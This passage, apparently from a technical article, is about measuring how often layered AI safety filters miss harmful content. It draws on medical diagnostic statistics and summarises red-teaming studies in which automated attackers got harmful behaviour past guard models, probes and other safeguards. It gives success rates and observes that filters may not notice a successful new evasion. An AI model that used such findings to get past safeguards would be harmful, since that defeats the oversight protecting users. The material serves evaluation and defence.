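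Labels on passed items also improve the model's estimate only if the model can fit them. If it has no class for hidden harmful items, thousands of unlabelled verdicts will hold its parameters nearly fixed, and finding 15 harmful items when the model predicted 4 will hardly change the estimate. A developer should therefore compare the harmful share among the labelled passed items with the share the model predicts. If the two clearly differ, the direct count is the better estimate of the veto stack's misses.

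Albert's *Imputation approaches for estimating diagnostic accuracy for multiple tests* (2007) fills in the missing labels instead of fitting a semi-latent model, and finds this simpler and more robust to modelling assumptions. *A Bayesian approach to simultaneously adjusting for verification and reference standard bias* (Lu, Dendukuri and colleagues, 2010) addresses the case where the labelled items are unrepresentative and the labels are sometimes wrong. In a filter study, this would mean modelling the human reviewers' error rates too, which adds unknowns that the data or the prior must determine.

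### When the labelled items are unrepresentative

Both uses of labels fail, in different ways, if the labelled items differ from the rest in ways that the verdicts don't capture. The limits are wide and depend mainly on the assumption that the minimum accuracy applies to the traffic. If it doesn't, the limits can exclude the true miss rate. Suppose investigators supply the harmful items used to measure filter A, and these are mostly blatant, so A appears to catch at least 90%. The formula then gives an upper limit of 3.3% for the veto stack's miss rate, when the true rate is 14%. A large enough error would be detectable, because any minimum above 93% implies fewer harmful items in total than the 860 that reviewers have already found.

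A model with labels usually gives a narrower interval, but it must assume a suitable form of dependence, and the labelled items must be properly chosen. If many of the labelled passed items came from user reports, the model would overestimate the veto stack's miss rate, as would a direct audit. With filter A, unrepresentative labels instead made the system look better. The confidence interval doesn't reflect either bias, because it accounts only for random variation in the labels.

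Sometimes you can tell from the verdicts alone that the labelled set doesn't match the traffic. The toxicity data include another 28,194 responses for which only the number of votes is available. The three models unanimously flagged 44.4% of these. In the labelled set, they unanimously flagged 26.2% of the toxic responses and 4.3% of the others, so no mixture of the two groups could reach 44.4%. The models' joint behaviour must therefore differ between the two sets. The published range for the prevalence in the larger set, 55.4% to 100%, still holds if the models are on average at least as accurate there as in the labelled set. But if the extra agreement comes from false alarms, the prevalence could be below 55.4%.

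Chen, Rambachan and Tamer propose a formal test of this kind, which measures how far the observed frequencies would have to move to fit the assumptions. They also recommend estimating the accuracy limits and the flag rates on different samples, and choosing the agreement patterns before looking at the unlabelled data, because searching through many patterns for the narrowest range favours ranges that are narrow by luck.

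### Stating the assumptions

Medical researchers have a standard for reporting latent class studies, which developers of filters could adapt. STARD-BLCM, published in 2017, modifies an older checklist for diagnostic studies to cover those that use Bayesian latent class models. In a letter about it, Kostoulas, Nielsen and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting guidelines for diagnostic accuracy studies that use Bayesian latent class models*, describe three additions:

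- The authors must define the hidden condition, taking into account what the tests actually detect. A filter developer would have to explain what the "harmful" class contains and how it relates to the written policy.
- They must describe the model and its assumptions in detail. A meta-analysis had found that 28% of latent class studies gave no evidence that anyone had checked the assumptions or the fit.
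- They must report and justify the priors, in the main analysis and in the sensitivity analyses. This matters most for models that aren't identifiable.

*Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients*, a study of typhoid tests in Nairobi, follows the standard. It lists its assumptions and justifies conditional independence by noting that the three tests have different targets. One detects antibodies to two parts of the bacterium, another detects the bacterium's antigens, and the third detects two classes of antibody. These details let a reader see that two of the tests depend on the patient's immune response, so both might miss someone who has not yet produced antibodies. A developer who calls two filters independent because one is a probe and the other a judge should likewise disclose whether they share training data.

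Following the reporting standard doesn't ensure that a model's assumptions are true. The EQUATOR Network's *STARD-BLCM* page notes that such guidelines don't prescribe how to design or conduct research. A developer could describe an independence model perfectly and still understate the miss rate by a factor of 50. The sensitivity analysis might reveal such an error if it includes assumptions that would change the answer. *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records* fits an independence model alongside its dependence models. For a veto stack, the analysis should also allow for a class of harmful items that no filter detects, and report the estimated miss rate for several sizes of that class.

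## Does an estimate hold for attackers and for changed traffic?

An accurate estimate of a filter's miss rate can be out of date a month later. The mix of easy and hard items may have changed, the developer may have started using the filter with a new model, or users may have learned what gets through. Any of these can also change how much the filters' misses overlap, so a veto stack's miss rate can change by a larger factor than that of any single layer.

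### The spectrum effect

Ransohoff and Feinstein described this problem in medicine in 1978, observing that a study can misrepresent a test's performance if the study's patients cover too narrow a range. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why. Many diseases come in degrees, and tests most often misclassify people who are close to the line between ill and healthy. If a larger share of the ill people in one population are close to that line, the test has a lower sensitivity in that population.

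In their hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity of 97% in a study that compares infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from its orthopaedic clinic. In a second study, of the general population, its sensitivity is 72%, so the miss rate is 28% instead of 3%. A developer who tests a filter on blatant violations and ordinary conversation, with nothing in between, is using the same design as the first study.

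*Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* (Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues, 2009) reports a similar gap in real patients. Pathologists used a microscope to look for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in samples from Portugal and Mozambique, and a DNA test served as the reference. They found 96.2% of the infections in the Portuguese samples but only 66.3% in the Mozambican ones. Prevalence can't explain much of the difference, since the DNA test was positive for 98% of the Portuguese patients and 93% of the Mozambican ones. The likely reason is that the Mozambican infections were milder. Among infections that both methods detected, 20.6% were mild in Mozambique and 5.0% in Portugal.

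When traffic changes, the rate at which two filters both miss can change faster than each filter's own miss rate. In the example of Eckhardt and Lee's model, where a tenth of the harmful items are hard, each filter misses 10% and both miss 3.25%. If the share of hard items rises to 30%, each filter misses 20% and both miss 9.25%. Phi rises from 0.25 to 0.33, although neither filter has changed.

A developer who knows the miss rates for each kind of item can recalculate the totals for a new mix. This works as long as the rates within each kind stay the same, which they won't if people rewrite a request until it gets through.

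### Three questions about layers under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed's *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* measures what happens when an attacker adapts to each safeguard. It separates three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- **Behaviour-level co-vulnerability.** The attacker works through a list of harmful behaviours against each safeguard separately, and can use a different prompt each time. Do the same behaviours get past both safeguards?
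- **Prompt-level co-failure.** Both safeguards receive the same prompt. How often do both fail? This is the joint miss rate J.
- **Assembled-stack residual.** The attacker works against the complete system. How many behaviours get through?

None of these determines the others. Suppose an attacker gets every behaviour past filter A and every behaviour past filter B, but only with prompts that the other filter would catch. Co-vulnerability is then complete, but J is zero on those prompts. Together, the filters might stop every behaviour or none, depending on whether the attacker can find prompts that pass both.

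The experiment tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, and then on Llama-2-7B, which refuses harmful requests much more readily. The strongest safeguard was a guard model, a separate language model trained to classify prompts and responses. The others were two probes, two statistical checks on the prompt's text, an instruction that encourages refusal, and a method that runs several altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote. An automated attacker that knew which safeguard it faced tried to elicit 100 harmful behaviours despite each one, in three independent runs. A language model graded the responses. With no safeguard, the attacker elicited 74% of the behaviours from Vicuna.

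### Shared weaknesses with no safeguard present

For the 15 pairs of safeguards that don't include the guard model, phi between the behaviours that got through was 0.49 to 0.65 on Vicuna. Alotaibi and Ahmed also compared the attacker's three runs against Vicuna with no safeguard, and the average phi between two of those runs was 0.62. Five of the 15 pairs exceeded this baseline, by at most 0.026, but the three estimates behind the baseline ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, so no pair measurably exceeded it. The phi values for the pairs therefore don't show on their own that the safeguards have much the same weaknesses.

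The baseline is so high because some behaviours are much easier than others to get from Vicuna. Controlling for how often each behaviour succeeded against the unprotected model lowered the average phi by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. Eckhardt and Lee's explanation applies here too, except that much of the difficulty comes from the model being guarded. A developer who tested only the protected versions could easily have attributed all of the correlation to the safeguards.

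Essentially everything that got past the guard model also got past one of the text checks, even though phi was at most 0.11 for pairs that include the guard model. The guard model let through 3% of behaviours and the text check let through 72%, and for those rates 0.11 is about the highest phi possible. The low phi is therefore not evidence that the guard model fails on different behaviours.

To measure prompt-level co-failure, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 of the attacker's final prompts through every safeguard around Vicuna. The guard model blocked 786. Four other safeguards each blocked between 0 and 30 and otherwise returned Vicuna's own response. Two of these four blocked nothing, so they had a phi of exactly 1 with each other and with the unprotected model. Their phi with each other could be mistaken for an identical blind spot if seen alone. Including the unprotected model in the comparison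 is an easy way to find layers that do nothing.

### Testing the assembled system

The attacker then targeted the combined safeguards. The table compares the results with the estimate from the separate tests, which is the share of behaviours that had got past every safeguard individually.

| System | Implied by separate tests | Assembled system | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, six layers (no guard model) | 47% | 57% | 65% |
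| Vicuna, seven layers | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Llama-2, six layers (no guard model) | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Llama-2, seven layers | 0.3% | 0% | 1.3% |

Both six-layer systems let through significantly more than the separate tests implied. With the guard model included, too little got through for a useful comparison.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards. Earlier layers can change the input to later ones. The instruction that encourages refusal changes the model's input text, and the voting method replaces the user's prompt with altered copies, so a probe may receive activations unlike those it was calibrated on. Even if no layer alters anything, a prompt has to get past every layer at once, and a prompt designed for one layer may not get past the others.

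The clearest evidence that the safeguards interact comes from harmless prompts. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the safeguards around Vicuna separately, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one of them. The full seven-layer system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone.

For the attacks, though, chance could account for much of the gap. A behaviour counts as getting past six safeguards in separate tests only if the attacker succeeds in six separate searches, and any search can fail through bad luck. Two searches against unprotected Vicuna, each succeeding on 74% of behaviours with a phi of 0.62 between them, would both succeed on only about 67%, a shortfall of 7 percentage points with no safeguards to interact. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four assembled pairs of safeguards and found gaps of 7 to 9 points. Whichever explanation is right, the separate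 tests made the system look safer than it was.

Adding layers also helped little. None of the four pairs let through less than its better member did alone. Six layers together improved on the best single layer among them by about 7 points on Vicuna and did no better than it on Llama-2.

### A different attacker and a different model

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the Vicuna experiment with a second automated attacker that used a different search method. It considered only 24 candidate prompts per behaviour, compared with 720 for the first. It did worse than the first attacker against six of the seven safeguards but much better against the guard model.

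| | First attacker | Second attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| The other six safeguards | 65–75% | 7–24% |

A developer who had tested only against the first attacker would have concluded that the guard model did nearly all the work. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that 81% of the second attacker's attempts still failed against it, but 78% failed with no safeguard at all. (This comparison may be a little unfair to the guard model, because searches against a safeguard started from what the attacker had already found against the unprotected model.)

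A filter's measured performance also depends on the model it guards. The middle-layer probe blocked 30 of the 800 attack prompts on Vicuna, while a version retrained for Llama-2 blocked 514 of the 800 collected on that model. On Llama-2, outcomes were almost the same with and without the probe (phi was 0.965), because the model would have resisted most of the blocked prompts anyway. The 64% block rate is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the probe prevented. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ, so their miss rates also need to be measured again for each model.

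The experiments used old, small models, only 100 behaviours, and single-message attacks. The share of the correlation that difficulty explained also varied, from 71% in the main experiment to 48% with the second attacker and 34% on Llama-2, so none of these figures should be applied to a current system.

The grader also made errors. In 4.7% of cases, grading the same response twice gave different verdicts on whether an attack had succeeded. One author labelled 618 responses, mostly ones that were difficult for the grader, and judged 494 of them harmful. The grader had caught 69% of those. Using the human labels where they existed lowered the baseline phi to 0.594, and no pair was above it, so the main finding about pairs still holds.

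More basically, the method works only when safeguards sometimes fail. None of 300 attempts got through all seven layers on Llama-2. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the miss rate at 1%, but only for that attacker with that search budget. Reliability engineers' models of coincident failure assume a fixed distribution of inputs, whereas an attacker chooses inputs after looking for what the layers have in common.

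### Carrying error rates from one agent to another

Estimates can fail to hold in new settings even when nobody is trying to defeat the system. Ameur and colleagues study AI judges that decide whether an agent completed a task. Evaluators often measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity once, then use the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct its verdicts on every agent. This assumes the judge is equally accurate for all of them.

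Hiding the agent's identity from the judge doesn't guarantee that this assumption holds, because agents leave different records. In an earlier analysis cited by Ameur and colleagues, three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes when the record of the agent's actions was short, but only 18% to 48% when it was long. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and it doesn't establish that length caused the drop. With judges like these, an agent that works in many small steps would leave a long record and seem less successful than it is.

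Let r₀ and f₀ be the judge's sensitivity and false alarm rate in the original measurement, r and f its actual rates for the new agent, and θ the true share of positive items. The corrected estimate is then wrong by

[θ(r − r₀) + (1 − θ)(f − f₀)]/(r₀ − f₀)

For a filter developer, θ is the harmful share of traffic. If a judge's sensitivity falls from 90% to 60% on new traffic, the estimate of θ is about a third too low. When harm is rare, a tiny change in the false alarm rate matters far more. In the direct audit, an error of 0.01 percentage points in that rate turned 400 misses into an estimate of about 1,500.

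More judges or more calls don't reliably help. A majority vote over repeated calls makes a judge more accurate on records it usually gets right and less accurate on those it usually gets wrong, so the bias can increase or decrease.

Measuring the judge separately for each kind of record is better but takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 kinds, defined by length, type of task and number of tool calls. With 600 labels, they could measure the judge only on kinds that made up an average of 21% of the new agent's records. With 4,800 labels, that share rose to 80%, but the typical error in the success rate was still 7.7 percentage points. Having people label a random 12% of the new agent's own records reduced the error to about 2 points.

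They therefore recommend a randomised audit of each agent:

1. Fix the population of tasks, and give every record a known chance of human review that never falls below a set minimum.
2. Label a random pilot sample. Use it to check the judge's accuracy and to find the kinds of record whose outcome is hardest to predict.
3. Draw a second random sample with more labels on those kinds.
4. Predict the outcome of every record, then use the labels to correct the average, as in prediction-powered inference, but with each record's correction divided by its chance of selection.

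Poor predictions again don't bias the estimate, provided the labels are right and each record's prediction was made without using that record's own label. If an audit isn't feasible and the earlier measurements don't cover the new agent's records, Ameur and colleagues advise reporting a range.

In a simulation with four agents, the usual correction was wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points. It never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts, even though the judge's average error rates were known exactly. The audited estimates were biased by less than 0.3 points.

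The protocol also includes intervals that, like those in the study of misinformation headlines, stay valid under repeated checks. In 200 simulated audits, ordinary 95% intervals recalculated after every record contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of audits. The new intervals are wider and did so in 99.5%. The guarantee holds only if the agent stays the same throughout the audit, so an updated model needs a new one.

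These results come mainly from simulated data, and the tasks had outcomes common enough to measure with modest samples. In the direct-audit example, labelling 12% of the traffic would mean reading 1.2 million exchanges. The principle that labels must come from the traffic the estimate describes still applies to filters.

### Average miss rate and attacker effort

A developer could audit its traffic perfectly and still not know how hard the system is to defeat. Suppose 10,000 harmful requests arrive in a month. Ordinary users send 9,900 of them, and the filters miss 5% of those. One person who has found a reliable way through sends the other 100, and the filters miss 95% of those. The overall miss rate is 5.9%, compared with 5% without that person, who may be the user the developer most needed to stop.

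The same issue arises in tests with repeated attempts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) distinguishes the average success rate over all attempts from the share of harmful goals for which at least one attempt succeeds within a fixed number of queries. Suppose the average is 1% and each goal gets 100 attempts. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance, at least one succeeds for 63% of goals. If every attempt succeeds on 1% of goals and fails on the rest, that share is 1%.

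OpenAI uses the stricter measure in one test of Astra, which it ran without the production filters. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts. For a separate test on a fixed set of adversarial prompts, OpenAI warns that the older models' scores don't represent performance on real traffic, because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models.

Red-teaming, in which testers try to get past the safeguards, measures the time, skill and access that this takes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer could record each tester's results as a curve of harmful requests fulfilled against time spent. The developer would then adjust the curves for safeguards tested separately, such as account bans, and extrapolate from them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), an expert needed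 10 minutes to find a general way past one system's biological safeguards and over 7 hours for another system released six months later. The institute's testers had found such a method for every system they had tried. The later system took much longer to get past, but once an attacker has succeeded, the miss rate for that person could be close to 100% on either system.

The effort also depends on what the testers try and what they can see. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, distinguishes tests using attacks held back during development, which show whether a defence generalises, from tests using new attacks designed against the finished defence. For Astra, OpenAI tested the model and its safeguards together, and one part of the automated testing used about 200,000 GPU-hours for the tested model alone. The testers could often read the model's reasoning and the safeguards'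 internal policies, which should make weaknesses easier to find. They found new ways past the safeguards in cybersecurity, which OpenAI then addressed. Four outside organisations found none that met the company's severity criteria. Their result is evidence that getting past the safeguards takes considerable effort, but it can't be converted into the share of harmful traffic that gets through.

The filters' verdicts also might not show that an attacker had succeeded. If a new method makes harmful items look harmless to every filter, those items form the invisible class in the earlier example of two worlds with identical verdicts. A latent class model refitted to the new traffic could give the same estimated miss rate as before.
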